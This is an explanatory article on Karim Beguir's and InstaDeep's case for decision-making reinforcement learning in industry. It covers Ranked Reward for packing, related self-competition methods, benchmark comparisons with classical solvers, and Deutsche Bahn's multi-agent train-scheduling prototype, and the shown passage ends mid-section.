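# Karim Beguir on decision-making AI and reinforcement learning for industry

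## Beguir's argument for AI that makes decisions

Karim Beguir is a French-Tunisian applied mathematician and the chief executive of InstaDeep, an AI company. He grew up in Tataouine in southern Tunisia, studied in France and the United States, and worked in finance at firms including JPMorgan and Bank of America. He and Zohra Slim, a self-taught computer enthusiast, founded InstaDeep in Tunis in 2014 with two computers and $2,000, as Khiri (2024) reports in *InstaDeep CEO takes AI from Tunis to London*. The German biotechnology company BioNTech bought InstaDeep in 2023.

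InstaDeep calls what it sells "decision-making AI". Beguir and his colleague Alexandre Laterre make the most detailed case for it in *Solving Logistics Problems with Deep RL* (2019), slides they prepared for a talk at a conference of the chipmaker NVIDIA. They argue that companies plan with methods that never learn, and that programs that learn by trial and error can do better.

### Recognising a pattern and choosing an action

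A pattern-recognition program takes an input and returns a label, such as the name of the person in a photo or the word someone spoke. People can label thousands of examples in advance, and each answer is right or wrong on its own. A decision-making system returns an action or a whole plan, such as which train goes first through a junction or where a box goes in a container. Usually nobody can supply the correct answers, because nobody knows the best plan. The choices also depend on one another, since a box badly placed at the start is still in the way twenty boxes later.

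Everyday AI includes both kinds. In *3 questions to Karim Beguir*, an interview by the French AI company Preligens, Beguir gives the examples of a phone that unlocks by recognizing a face, a search engine that interprets a query, and software that finds the quickest driving route. Only choosing the route is a decision, and ordinary algorithms do that very well without learning anything, though most industrial planning is harder.

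A delivery van with 10 stops can visit them in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders. A computer that checks a billion orders a second can check them all in under four milliseconds. With 20 stops there are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and the same computer needs 77 years. With 25 stops it needs about 490 million years. Mathematicians call the search for the best arrangement combinatorial optimization. Checking every order soon becomes impractical as stops are added, but other methods can find a good order, or even the best one, without checking them all.

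### How the methods work

A solver, such as the commercial program Gurobi, works on a mathematical model made up of quantities to choose, constraints on them, and a cost to minimize. It divides the possible plans into groups and computes a lower bound on the cost of the plans in each group. If that bound is higher than the cost of a plan it has already found, it discards the whole group. For example, if the bound shows that every 20-stop round beginning with a particular three stops is too long, the solver rules out about 3.6 × 10^14 orders at once. When no remaining group could contain a better plan, the solver has proved that its plan is the best. Operations research, the older discipline of mathematical planning, routinely uses such models.

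A heuristic is a rule of thumb written as a program. A program that follows the rule "drive to the nearest stop not yet visited" can plan a route almost instantly, but it may leave a remote farm until last, which adds a long detour. Packing containers requires a different rule.

Instead of using such rules, Monte Carlo search plays out many random continuations from the current position and picks the move with the best average result. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) stores the results in a tree of moves and runs most of its simulations on branches that have done well so far. More simulations tend to produce better choices, so a search that has to stop after a second may choose a poor move.

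Deep learning adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs fit a set of examples. Beguir and Laterre classify it as pattern recognition and list two strengths: a network is quick, because an answer takes one function call, and it generalises. Reinforcement learning (RL) adds trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earned more reward. For the van, the state is its position and the remaining stops, the action is the next stop, and the reward could be minus the distance driven.

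Deep RL uses a neural network to choose or evaluate actions. The network can learn two functions. The policy, π(a | s), is the probability of choosing action a in state s. The value, V(s), estimates the total reward still to come from state s. Both greatly reduce the computation needed for tree search, since the policy narrows the search to likely moves and the value makes it unnecessary to play each line to its end. If the policy leaves three plausible stops at each step and the value estimates the reward after the fifth, the program compares 3^5 = 243 sequences for the van's first five stops instead of all 1,860,480.

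AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go, combines these parts in a loop. Search guided by the network finds better moves than the network would pick alone. Training then makes the network more likely to choose those moves, so the next search starts from a stronger network. The program practises by playing against itself, which is called self-play, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is and it has to keep improving to win.

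### The argument of 2019

Beguir starts with how companies plan now. In the abstract of the talk, Beguir (2019) writes that classical algorithms search a large space for an acceptable solution and rely on "arbitrary heuristics" to shrink it. Beguir promises a method without such human-made simplifications.

The slides then compare the alternatives. Solvers guarantee the best answer but scale poorly to large problems. Heuristics are fast and scale well, but someone has to tailor them to one problem, and they guarantee nothing. Monte Carlo search is also fast and needs no special rule, but it offers "no guarantee of short-term optimality", which presumably means the move it picks in the time available may not be the best. Beguir and Laterre's objection to all three is "No Learning!" The methods do not reuse past computations, so a parcel firm that plans its rounds every morning would run a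 search much like the previous day's. They also cannot generalise to unseen cases, and engineers may have to redesign them when the constraints change.

Beguir and Laterre propose deep RL as the remedy, mainly because of its record in games. By their figures, chess offers about 35 possible moves at a time and Go about 250, while OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, chose among roughly 1,000. For AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, they put the number of possibilities at 10^1685, compared with 10^170 for Go. They reason that if deep RL can handle that many possibilities, it can handle logistics. They also report that in their own work, an agent trained with Ranked Reward, InstaDeep's substitute for self-play in problems without an opponent, beat solvers and advanced heuristics at packing.

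A huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. Sorting a thousand numbers means finding one order among about 10^2567, far more than the figure for StarCraft, yet any laptop does it in an instant. A problem is hard when it lacks a structure that a method can exploit, and a railway timetable and a StarCraft match differ in structure as well as in size. The games do show that a network can learn to navigate a huge space that nobody knew how to simplify by hand, but this took a lot of computing. OpenAI Five used 190 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, and AlphaStar's budget was several million dollars, according to the slides.

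### Cost, speed and quality

Most of the complaints about classical methods concern time and labour. Solvers scale poorly, so proving the quality of a plan takes too long. Reusing past computations would save computing, and redesigning the methods takes engineers' time. Only one complaint concerns the quality of the plans, which heuristics and Monte Carlo search don't guarantee. Deep RL doesn't guarantee it either. A company that replaces a solver with a trained network therefore gives up the proof of quality. A company that replaces a heuristic may well get better plans, but it can only find out by measuring.

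The economic argument is that learning moves work from the moment of decision to an earlier training period. If training costs T, a solver run costs c and a call to the network costs d, training pays for itself after T/(c − d) decisions. In a hypothetical case where training costs €200,000 and saves €2 per decision, it breaks even at 100,000 decisions. A taxi fleet reaches that number quickly, but a firm planning the layout of a single warehouse never does. Deadlines also matter, because a plan that arrives too late is worthless. A solver stopped early to meet a deadline can still be useful, since it usually has a plan by then and its bounds limit how far that plan can be from the best.

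The complaint about unseen cases holds for solvers only if it is about speed, since a solver gets no faster after solving a thousand similar problems. It handles a new case as well as an old one because it doesn't rely on earlier cases. A trained network's plans, however, may get worse when tomorrow's orders differ from those it was trained on. The complaint about redesign is fair for heuristics but weaker for solvers, where a new constraint often takes a few more lines in the model, though it may slow the search. A learned system also needs work, because engineers must add the new rule to the simulator and will often have to train the system again.

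Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the digitisation programme of the German railways, writes that the time to compute an optimal rescheduling of trains typically grows exponentially with the number of trains, which supports Beguir's argument that solvers scale badly. InstaDeep (2020) went too far in presenting it as common knowledge that operations research methods do not scale to large problems. In the same year, the Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB) reported that the long-distance division of the national railway, Deutsche Bahn, was already using the institute's optimizer to plan its fleet of ICE high-speed trains. INFORMS's *2020 Edelman Finalist*, a notice from the professional society for operations research, describes a new generation of operations research methods as the cornerstone of the railway's plan for growth.

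Fleet planning happens well ahead of departure, so the ICE case provides little evidence about decisions due in seconds. But slides by Deutsche Bahn (2024) show that the company was pursuing both approaches even for dispatching, which involves rearranging trains when something goes wrong. One of its tools centres on mathematical optimization and another on reinforcement learning with simulation.

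### What a game has and a business lacks

AlphaZero's training depends on chess having exact rules and a single undisputed score. The rules serve as a perfect simulator, so a program can play millions of real games against itself.

Part of the objection does not apply to the newer games. As CNRS Le Journal's *L'intelligence artificielle devient stratège* explains, StarCraft II runs in real time and hides the opponent's moves outside a player's field of view, so AlphaStar succeeded without full information or turns. But it still trained in the game itself, and a match still ended in a win or a loss.

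A railway has no such copy, so someone first has to build a simulation. Digitale Schiene Deutschland describes models that learn through success and failure in a realistic simulation of railway operations. If the simulation is wrong about how long a train takes to clear a platform, the network learns to run trains based on the wrong time. Packing is closer to chess because geometry supplies most of the rules and a computer can check them exactly, so the precedent is stronger for packing than for railways.

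Defining the score is difficult for both packing and railways. Beguir and Laterre reward a packing for its density and stability, so someone has to decide how much empty space to accept for more stability. A railway has to weigh one long delay against many short ones. Misha Laskin, a reinforcement learning researcher, says in Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI's Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs* that real tasks often lack a true reward and that clever systems can exploit a substitute. Solvers also need a stated objective and will optimise a bad one just as readily, so this objection applies to automated planning in general. Only the need for a simulator to practise in applies especially to RL.

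Beguir knows that using RL in industry differs from using it in games. He discussed the differences between RL for games and RL for circuit boards in a 2020 episode of the TWIML AI podcast, *Automating Electronic Circuit Design with Deep RL with Karim Beguir*, according to its show notes. In November 2025, a teaser on InstaDeep's home page, *Decision-Making AI For The Enterprise*, contrasted RL's successes in Atari games and Go with its "messy" applications outside them.

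### Replacement or combination

The argument has two versions, and the bolder one comes mostly from InstaDeep. In mid-October 2019, the company announced a podcast with Beguir and wrote that AI can "much better" serve problems that companies had traditionally solved with existing algorithms. The host's notes to Intel's *InstaDeep Reinforcement Learning Accelerating an AI-First World* contain nearly the same sentence, so it reads as promotional copy and cannot be treated as Beguir's own wording.

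Two weeks later, Beguir made a more modest claim in a press release about InstaDeep's contract to develop a planning system for Deutsche Bahn (InstaDeep, 2019): "We differentiate ourselves by applying Deep Reinforcement Learning combined with Operations Research". Combining the two can preserve the strengths of the older operations research methods. For instance, a neural network might propose which train should wait, and a solver could then work out exact times that satisfy every safety rule.

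The 2019 slides also suggest that Beguir wants to add learning from experience to search, which is easier to defend than discarding the classical methods. The slides list search without learning among the flawed classical methods. As a remedy, they recommend an AlphaZero-like program that combines a network, a training process in which the program plays against itself, and Monte Carlo tree search for planning.

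### After the rise of language models

From late 2022, ChatGPT led the public to associate AI with text, but Beguir continued to focus on industrial planning. TIME, in an early 2024 profile, contrasted his interest in tools for many industries with the chatbot's conversational skill, though the comparison was the magazine's rather than his. In an interview for *African AI pioneer InstaDeep ready for future after €500m takeover* (Thomas, 2024), Beguir compared AI to electricity because the same technology lies behind uses that look unrelated. He named electrical grids and train networks among InstaDeep's projects.

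Beguir makes his clearest statement of this period in TechCrunch's *Where we are today in biology AI is similar to GPT* (2024). He expects industrial optimization and AI agents, "working hand in hand with human colleagues", to transform industrial efficiency, and says that InstaDeep has worked on this for years. The interviewer adds that Beguir takes pride in steering away from simpler uses such as generating text. Reinforcement learning has always used "agent" to mean a program that chooses actions, so the idea is older than the recent talk of AI agents.

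The detailed case against older methods now appears in product claims and in the writing of Beguir's colleagues. *CEO Interview with Karim Beguir of InstaDeep* (Nenni, 2025) includes the claim that RL routes circuit boards beyond the capabilities of traditional software, but the answers are promotional and give no measurements. In spring 2026, after InstaDeep had signed a partnership with the German pump maker Wilo, Beguir spoke of expertise in "two main domains: biology and industrial optimisation". He is quoted in *Strategic Partnerships for AI-based Water Innovations* by Rehman (2026), InstaDeep's head of strategic partnerships, who repeats much of the 2019 argument that rule-based systems soon reach their limits and that an RL system improves with experience. Rehman adds conditions that the slides had left out. Good data and knowledge of the trade matter as much as the algorithm, and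 nobody can allow trial and error in a working water supply, so Wilo is to develop its agents in simulation before using any of them on a real network.

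## Ranked Reward: learning to pack boxes by beating one's own record

The packing result in Beguir and Laterre's slides relies on a method that they and eight InstaDeep colleagues had published a year earlier. In *Ranked Reward*, Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) wanted to give a packing program the kind of well-matched opponent that a chess program gets from self-play. A chess program can't learn which moves help if its opponent is so weak that it always wins or so strong that it always loses. Packing has no opponent, and it ends with a score rather than a win or a loss. Ranked Reward, or R2, makes up for this by comparing each score with the program's own recent scores.

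### The packing task

The program must pack a set of items into a single bin and make that bin as small as possible, whereas the textbook problem is to use as few bins of a fixed size as possible. The state consists of all the items and the positions of those already packed. In each action, the program picks an unpacked item, a place for it and one of its possible orientations (two in 2D, six in 3D). Items may not overlap, and something must support each item's centre of gravity.

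The reward is zero until the program places the last item, and then it is C*/C. In 2D, C is half the perimeter of the smallest bin that encloses the packing, or W + H. In 3D, C is half the bin's surface area, or LW + WH + LH. C* is the same measure for an ideal square or cube with the same area or volume as the items.

For example, items with a total area of 100 would ideally fill a 10 × 10 square, so C* = 20. If the program packs them into a 10 × 11 rectangle, C = 21 and the score is 20/21, or about 0.95. In 3D, items with a total volume of 1,000 packed into a 10 × 10 × 11 box score 300/320, or about 0.94.

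### How a score becomes a win or a loss

In each round of training, the program packs 50 random sets of items. Before every placement it runs a tree search of 300 simulations, guided by the network's policy and value. The final score r goes into a buffer that holds the last 250 scores, or five rounds' worth. The program takes a percentile of the buffer, such as the 75th, as its threshold r_α and gives the game a new reward z:

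- z = +1 if r > r_α, or if r = 1
- z = −1 if r < r_α
- z = +1 or −1 at random if r = r_α and r < 1

The network then trains on positions from the last 500 games. Its policy shifts towards the moves the search selected, and its value shifts towards z. The value therefore estimates the chance of beating the recent standard from a partly filled bin, rather than the final score.

Suppose the buffer holds only eight scores: 0.80, 0.83, 0.87, 0.87, 0.91, 0.91, 0.95 and 1.00. The 75th percentile is 0.91, so a new packing that scores 0.95 wins and one that scores 0.87 loses. As the program improves, low scores drop out of the buffer and the threshold rises. Once it reaches 0.95, a packing that scores 0.95 earns +1 or −1 at random, which averages zero, and only a better packing is sure to earn +1.

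If ties counted as wins, the program could keep scoring 0.95 and get +1 each time. If they counted as losses, a program that nearly always scored 0.95 would get −1 almost every time, as it would against a far stronger opponent. The coin toss doesn't apply to a perfect packing, because nothing can beat it.

Ranking also magnifies small differences in score. In the 2D puzzles with 10 items, a perfect packing scores only 0.04 or 0.05 more than the next best, a difference that a network predicting raw scores can easily miss. The choice of percentile determines how good a packing must be to count as a win. At 50%, many mediocre packings count, while at 90%, wins are so rare at first that the program has little to learn from.

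### Results with and without ranking

Laterre and colleagues made puzzles by cutting a square or cube at random into pieces. They compared R2 with four other methods on puzzles of 10, 20, 30 and 50 items, using a test set of 100 games. Plain tree search used 300 simulations per move, as R2 did, but evaluated positions by random playouts. The Lego heuristic starts with the largest item, then repeatedly picks the item that wastes the least space and the position that keeps the bin smallest. A supervised network learned from correct placements, which the researchers could work out because they had cut the puzzles. Gurobi had eight CPUs and five minutes, about as long as R2 took with its search.

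With search and a 75% threshold, R2 beat plain tree search, Lego and the supervised network at every puzzle size. The supervised network beat plain tree search and Lego on small puzzles, but its performance fell quickly on larger ones. Even without search, R2's network did at least as well as Lego and plain tree search. This supports Beguir's point that training can replace work a program would otherwise do when making a decision.

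An appendix gives exact scores for networks that choose each placement without search, which makes it easier to see what ranking adds to the learning itself:

| Mean score | 10 items | 20 items | 30 items | 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, no ranking | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| 2D, 50% threshold | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.954 | 0.960 |
| 2D, 75% threshold | 0.926 | 0.933 | 0.940 | 0.952 |
| 2D, 90% threshold | 0.950 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.958 |
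| 3D, no ranking | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.770 | 0.762 |
| 3D, 50% threshold | 0.902 | 0.850 | 0.844 | 0.838 |
| 3D, 75% threshold | 0.903 | 0.840 | 0.815 | 0.816 |
| 3D, 90% threshold | 0.871 | 0.832 | 0.815 | 0.817 |

In 3D, ranking clearly helps at every size. With 10 items, a score of 0.807 means the box has about 24% more surface area than the ideal cube, and the 50% threshold cuts that excess to about 11%. In 2D, the same threshold helps little with 10 items and not at all with 50.

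In 2D, the network does worse with the 75% threshold than with no ranking at all, although it learned best with that threshold during training and Laterre and colleagues chose it for the comparison with rivals. They found the 50% threshold more robust on test puzzles. The higher threshold may have fitted the network too closely to the puzzles it trained on.

### The claim to beat solvers

Laterre and colleagues conclude that R2 improves on Gurobi by more than 6%, and by up to 15% as the number of items grows. This is hard to reconcile with their report that Gurobi found optimal solutions for 10 items, since no method can beat an optimal solution. On larger puzzles Gurobi sometimes barely found a valid packing in five minutes, and its average reward fell towards zero.

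R2's advantage on large puzzles is real for a firm with a five-minute deadline, because a good packing is much more useful than none. But it mostly shows that Gurobi ran out of time on one mathematical model of the problem. A user can give Gurobi a heuristic's packing to improve, but Laterre and colleagues do not report trying this. The five-minute limit also excludes R2's training, which took up to two days on a graphics processor. Lego was the only hand-written heuristic in the comparison, so the experiment can't show how R2 ranks against packing heuristics in general.

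Each puzzle also began as a whole square or cube, so a packing without gaps always existed. Laterre and colleagues call this "an undesirable bias". Real items rarely fit together so neatly. But the bias makes the ranking more reliable, because the best packing of every puzzle scores 1 and so always counts as a win. With ordinary items, the best possible score might be 0.97 for one set and 0.88 for another, so an optimal packing of the second set could count as a loss.

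Laterre and colleagues recognise that unequal difficulty between puzzles adds noise to the reward. They suggest having the program play the same puzzle several times so that its scores are comparable. This brought no improvement in their tests, which they attribute to the puzzles being about equally hard. The method was therefore not tested on problems of unequal difficulty, for which it was intended.

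### Other uses of ranked reward

Wang, Preuss and colleagues at Leiden University applied R2 to Morpion Solitaire, a pencil-and-paper game in which each move adds a circle that completes a line of five. The score is the number of moves made before no more are possible. In *Tackling Morpion Solitaire with AlphaZero-like Ranked Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they report reaching 67 moves after about a week of training. The best human score was 68, but a search algorithm had reached 82 about a decade earlier. Tree search took too long to use in most of the training games, so this was not R2 at full strength. They also warn that a small buffer soon fills with scores close to 67, and the training then stops improving.

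Beloborodov, Ulanov and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Quantum-inspired Algorithm for Combinatorial Optimization*, attributed a similar problem to the coin toss. They worked on Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. Their program adjusts a setting of an existing optimization algorithm while it runs. On one network, many solutions worth 11,617 are easy to reach, while the best known is worth 11,620. Once most attempts tie at 11,617, about half of them earn +1 by chance, so the rare better solution, which also earns +1, hardly stands out.

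Their version replaces the coin toss for ties with a fixed reward that brings the average recent reward to zero. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, a score above it earns +0.99 and one below it earns −0.01. If 0.5% of recent attempts beat the threshold, 60% tie and the rest fall short, each tie earns about −0.002, which makes a better solution easy to recognise. On ten networks of 800 nodes, the change raised the share of problems solved from 0.70 to 0.80 with pre-training on random problems, and from 0.53 to 0.73 without it. But the program needed fresh tuning for each network, with about 128,000 sampled solutions, so it lost much of the reuse that Beguir expects from learning.

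In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2020), Schmidt, Moran and colleagues reward each game with the fraction of recent games it beats, instead of comparing it with a single threshold. With the eight packing scores above, a score of 0.95 would earn 6/8 and 0.87 would earn 2/8. They tested this only on a small two-player board game, where their program learned to play perfectly.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

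DeepMind dealt with unequal difficulty by comparing each new attempt with past results on the same problem. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) cites R2 as an earlier reward mechanism of this type. The program it describes builds on MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, and chooses how strongly to compress each frame of a video to keep quality high and the file within a size limit. It keeps a running average of its past results for each combination of video and size limit, so a fast-moving sports clip is never compared with a static interview. A new attempt wins or loses against that average first on keeping to the limit and then, if both are within it, on quality.

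On 3,062 five-second clips, the program's files were on average 6.28% smaller than the standard controller's at equal quality. According to DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022), the system then ran on part of YouTube's live traffic and reduced the data rate by 4% on average. This is good evidence that competing with one's own record can work in a commercial product, although the product was neither InstaDeep's nor a packing program. The task also suited RL because the real compression software served as the simulator and the program had to beat hand-written rules rather than a solver such as Gurobi. Mandhane and colleagues explain that mixed integer programming, the kind of mathematical model Gurobi solves, can't be used here because the compression software provides no equations for the model.

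Comparing final scores on the same problem isn't always enough. In *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems*, Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues (2023) let a program compete with an older version of itself from the same starting point. The network compares both unfinished solutions and estimates which will end better, so it can learn when one attempt pulled ahead. On round trips through 100 cities, the best version's routes were 3.2% longer than the optimum. Versions without competition were 18% to 27% over, even with twice as much search, and a version that competed only against the older program's final score was 44% over. On schedules for 20 jobs and 20 machines, the final-score version was 192% above the best known result, while the method that compares unfinished solutions was 21% above. Pirnay and colleagues did not test R2 itself, and the final-score version did well on smaller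 schedules, so the result is about how such methods scale.

### InstaDeep's later routing programs

InstaDeep's later work also compares attempts at the same problem, but it rewards the quality of the solution directly and needs no threshold from past games. *Winner Takes It All* (Grinsztajn, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, 2022) describes Poppy, a method that trains up to 32 policies together. All of them attempt each problem, and only the one with the best result learns from it. One policy might become good at clustered delivery stops and another at scattered ones, without anyone defining those types in advance. A company can then run all the policies and keep the best plan. Poppy gave the best results of any RL approach on two routing problems, on job-shop scheduling and on the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable load within a weight limit.

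A year later, *Combinatorial Optimization with Policy Adaptation using Latent Space Search* (Chalumeau, Bonnet and colleagues, 2023) introduced COMPASS, which replaced the separate policies with one network that has 16 adjustable inputs. Different settings produce different strategies, and training again improves only the setting that did best on each problem. For each new problem, an evolutionary search looks for settings that suit it, without retraining the network. COMPASS beat other RL methods on all 29 tasks in the study. Laterre co-wrote the paper, and its abstract is more cautious than the 2019 slides: RL "has not yet supplanted industrial solvers as the go-to solution".

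### Learned methods against the best classical programs

In *FrontierCO*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 16 learned methods on eight problems, none of them packing. They compared these methods with the strongest classical program for each problem, either a solver or a heuristic refined over many years. Every method had up to an hour per case. Some of the learned methods used trained neural networks, sometimes alongside a classical algorithm. In the others, a language model wrote and repeatedly revised a program.

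The table gives the best average result of each kind on the harder test cases. A gap of 0% means the result matches the best known solution, and a case without a valid solution counts as 100%.

| Problem, hard cases | Classical | Neural | Written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest round trip | 2.89% | 21.34% | 32.00% |
| Delivery rounds with limited van capacity | 6.74% | 11.35% | 6.52% |
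| Siting facilities with limited capacity | 0.01% | 55.35% | 7.41% |
| Siting a fixed number of facilities | 0.32% | 100% | 70.64% |
| Job-shop scheduling with a choice of machines | 0.01% | 1.03% | 1.14% |
| Cheapest network linking given points | 0.50% | 13.10% | 5.82% |
| Largest set of unconnected nodes | 2.65% | 5.24% | 4.02% |
| Smallest set of nodes adjacent to all others | 0.63% | 100% | 5.71% |

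The classical programs do best in seven of the eight rows. Some of their gaps are small partly because Feng and colleagues used longer Gurobi runs to set the best known solutions for two of the problems. That can't explain the result for round trips, where the reference solutions came from published records and the neural methods were still far behind.

Much of the neural methods' trouble comes from cases unlike those they trained on. One routing network, LEHD, had a gap of 0.72% on an older benchmark whose cases resembled its training data. In FrontierCO its gap was 10% on the easier round trips and 77% on the harder ones. Feng and colleagues mostly used networks that other researchers had trained, often on small artificial cases. A parcel firm that trained a network on its own rounds would probably do better than these figures suggest, as long as its rounds stayed similar. Still, Beguir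 and Laterre had listed generalization among the strengths of deep learning, and the networks in FrontierCO generalized poorly.

The neural methods were not faster on round trips either. In four seconds, the heuristic LKH-3 found a route through 13,509 American cities that was within 1.5% of the best. The quickest neural method took 42 seconds, and its route was 11.3% longer than the best. LKH-3 was faster and found shorter routes on all eleven maps in that comparison. Programmers had to tailor LKH-3 to routing, which is Beguir's complaint about heuristics, but that work is already done. A company whose problem has no such program would still have to do that work to use a heuristic.

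The neural methods look most useful for scheduling. On the hard job-shop cases, one came within 1.03% of the best known schedules in about a minute, and an RL method came within 1.50% in a similar time. The solver CPLEX came within 0.01% but used the full hour, though it may have found a good schedule much sooner.

Neural networks also improved weaker classical methods. Adding one to a simple route-improving heuristic cut its gap on easier round trips from 20.09% to 4.19%, and adding one to the solver SCIP cut its gap on easier facility problems from 6.50% to 3.22%. LKH-3 and Gurobi, without neural networks, still did better, with gaps of 0.03% and 0.00%. Feng and colleagues leave open whether combining learning with operations research also improves methods that are already strong.

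The language models came closest to overtaking the classical programs. One program they wrote won narrowly on the hard delivery rounds, and another won on the easier cases of the unconnected-nodes problem, with a gap of 1.30% against 1.51%. The programs' quality varied widely from problem to problem, but Feng and colleagues used o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and newer models may well do better. Most of the programs recombined known search techniques. Using language models in this way is another means of reducing the work of writing heuristics by hand, and the finished program needs little computing power and no neural network.

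## Scheduling trains with Deutsche Bahn

More than 40,000 trains a day run on the German rail network, and Deutsche Bahn alone has about 33,000 kilometres of track, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Artificial Intelligence in the Capacity and Traffic Management System*. Planners take months to prepare a timetable. When a train breaks down or a tree falls on the line, dispatchers rely largely on experience to decide which trains wait, overtake or take another route. They then usually phone the signallers who control the track, as Zieger and Richta (2025) explain in *DB InfraGO’s Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*. DB InfraGO is the Deutsche Bahn subsidiary that runs the tracks.

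One scheduling decision quickly leads to others. A dispatcher can move a slow freight train onto a side track so an express can pass, but a regional train may need that track ten minutes later. If the regional train then reaches a single-track line late, trains coming the other way have to wait too. Deutsche Bahn wants one program, the Capacity and Traffic Management System (CTMS), both to draw up timetables and to repair them during the day.

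### From a prototype to a seven-year partnership

Deutsche Bahn put the first CTMS contract out to tender in August 2019, and InstaDeep had won it by the end of September. The contract was for what InstaDeep called a "prototyping tool", so Deutsche Bahn was paying for research rather than a finished product.

From November 2020 to December 2021, Deutsche Bahn explored deep RL further in a project called "KI am Zug" (both "AI on the train" and "AI's turn"), with funding from the German environment ministry. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Artificial Intelligence as a game changer for Capacity and Traffic Management* (2022) reports that the resulting programs could plan for at least 300 trains on corridors with over 3,000 kilometres of track, and that computing time grew only in proportion to the size of the problem. Some prototypes scheduled track repairs together with the traffic. The announcement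 has no figures for delays and no comparison with a solver, so it is evidence that the programs could produce large plans quickly, but not that the plans were good.

In December 2022, Digitale Schiene Deutschland (2022) announced a partnership of up to seven years with InstaDeep. The partners were to build the optimizer at the core of the CTMS and get it ready for rollout across Germany.

### One neural network for every train

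Schneider, Roets and colleagues at Deutsche Bahn and InstaDeep describe the optimizer in *Intelligent Railway Capacity and Traffic Management Using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It treats each train as a separate agent, but one neural network makes the decisions for all of them, so experience with one train improves how the network controls the others.

For each train, the network receives a tree describing the tracks ahead. The tree branches wherever points (track switches) give the train a choice, and it includes the positions of nearby trains. If each set of points offers two tracks, looking five sets ahead produces up to 32 branches, and ten sets up to 1,024. The researchers therefore have to limit the depth of the tree, and they add a short summary of distant trains' tracks, speeds and destinations. The network then chooses a speed from a fixed list and sets the next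 points.

A train earns +1 for each stop it reaches and +1 for its final destination. A discount factor, γ, makes earlier rewards worth more, so a reward after t steps counts as γ^t. Each step in training lasts 20 seconds. If γ were 0.99, a stop reached after ten minutes, or 30 steps, would be worth 0.99^30 = 0.74, and one reached after 20 minutes would be worth 0.55. The network therefore learns to get trains to their stops quickly. But the reward doesn't depend on the timetable, so a train earns nothing extra for being punctual.

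The learning method, APEX DQN, trains the network to estimate Q(s, a), the total discounted reward after a train takes action a in situation s. After each step, training moves the estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Many simulations run in parallel, and the network trains most often on the steps where its estimate was furthest off.

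Steering each train separately keeps the computation small. If 40 trains had five possible actions each, a program choosing for all of them at once would face 5^40, or about 9 × 10^27, combinations at every step. Choosing separately requires only 40 × 5 = 200 estimates. But nothing in the program checks whether the 40 choices fit together. The program has to learn to make trains give way to one another, and Schneider and colleagues suggest that a more explicit reward for cooperation might help.

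This design differs from what Beguir advertised in 2019. It uses neither the tree search of the AlphaZero-like program in the slides nor the operations research mentioned in the press release.

### What the interlocking does and does not prevent

The neural network doesn't have to guarantee that trains never collide, because a separate safety system, the interlocking, lets a train proceed only when its route is clear and the points are in the right position. If the optimizer sent two trains towards the same piece of track, the interlocking would block one of the commands. This makes it much easier to justify using a neural network on a railway, because nobody has to prove that the network is always right.

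But the interlocking only keeps trains apart. If two trains face each other on a single-track line, it can hold them at a safe distance, but neither can go forward, and the trains behind them may soon be stuck as well. Railway researchers call this a deadlock. The interlocking also can't prevent long delays, missed connections or an order of trains that unfairly favours one company. Avoiding all these problems depends on the quality of the optimizer's choices.

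### The Magdeburg tests

Schneider and colleagues tested the program in a simulation of the railway around Magdeburg, with 29 stations and 343 kilometres of track. The simulation models acceleration, braking and individual points, and it can import real networks and timetables. Training took about 72 hours on 45 processors and covered 13 million steps, equal to roughly eight years of railway operation.

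The small-network test used 100 scenarios, each with ten trains at one busy station. On the full network, the researchers ran 72 scenarios with 17 to 41 freight, regional and long-distance trains, then repeated them with a heavily used track blocked. A run counted as a success if the train made all its requested stops and reached its destination. For comparison, a greedy program always drove trains at the highest permitted speed and picked at random among the routes to their destinations.

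| Test | Trained network | Greedy program |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 100% | 69% |
| Full network | 94% | 14% |
| Full network, track blocked | 94% | 16% |
| Full network, 19 trains | 100% | 32% |
| Full network, 41 trains | 99% | 10% |

The paper's text lists 16% instead of 14% for the greedy program on the full network without disturbances, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison.

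The most impressive result is that success didn't fall when the track was blocked. The network had trained with other blockages but probably never with that one. It diverted the trains due to use the track and moved other trains out of their way. It computed each schedule, covering 42 minutes of traffic on average, in under 30 seconds.

The greedy program is a very weak baseline because it never makes one train wait for another. Any dispatcher does better, and so would a simple rule such as first come, first served. The test shows that the network learned to coordinate trains, but not whether it does so better than existing methods.

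A success rate of 94% is also far too low for a railway. With 30 trains in the area, about two would fail to complete their runs within the simulated period. If the same share failed across Germany, dispatchers would have to intervene for 2,400 trains a day. The measure is lenient too, since a train that reaches every stop half an hour late still counts as a success.

It is also unclear how well the program handles heavier traffic. Schneider and colleagues write that success declines towards 90% beyond 22 trains, yet their table shows 99% for 41 trains. The 72 scenarios cover up to 25 different train counts, about three scenarios each, so the 99% may come from a few easy cases.

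### Speed and quality against a solver

Schneider and colleagues write that their program is significantly faster than mathematical optimization, but they didn't run a solver for comparison. They instead cite a 2023 paper about a different program by Gorsane and colleagues, also from InstaDeep and Deutsche Bahn.

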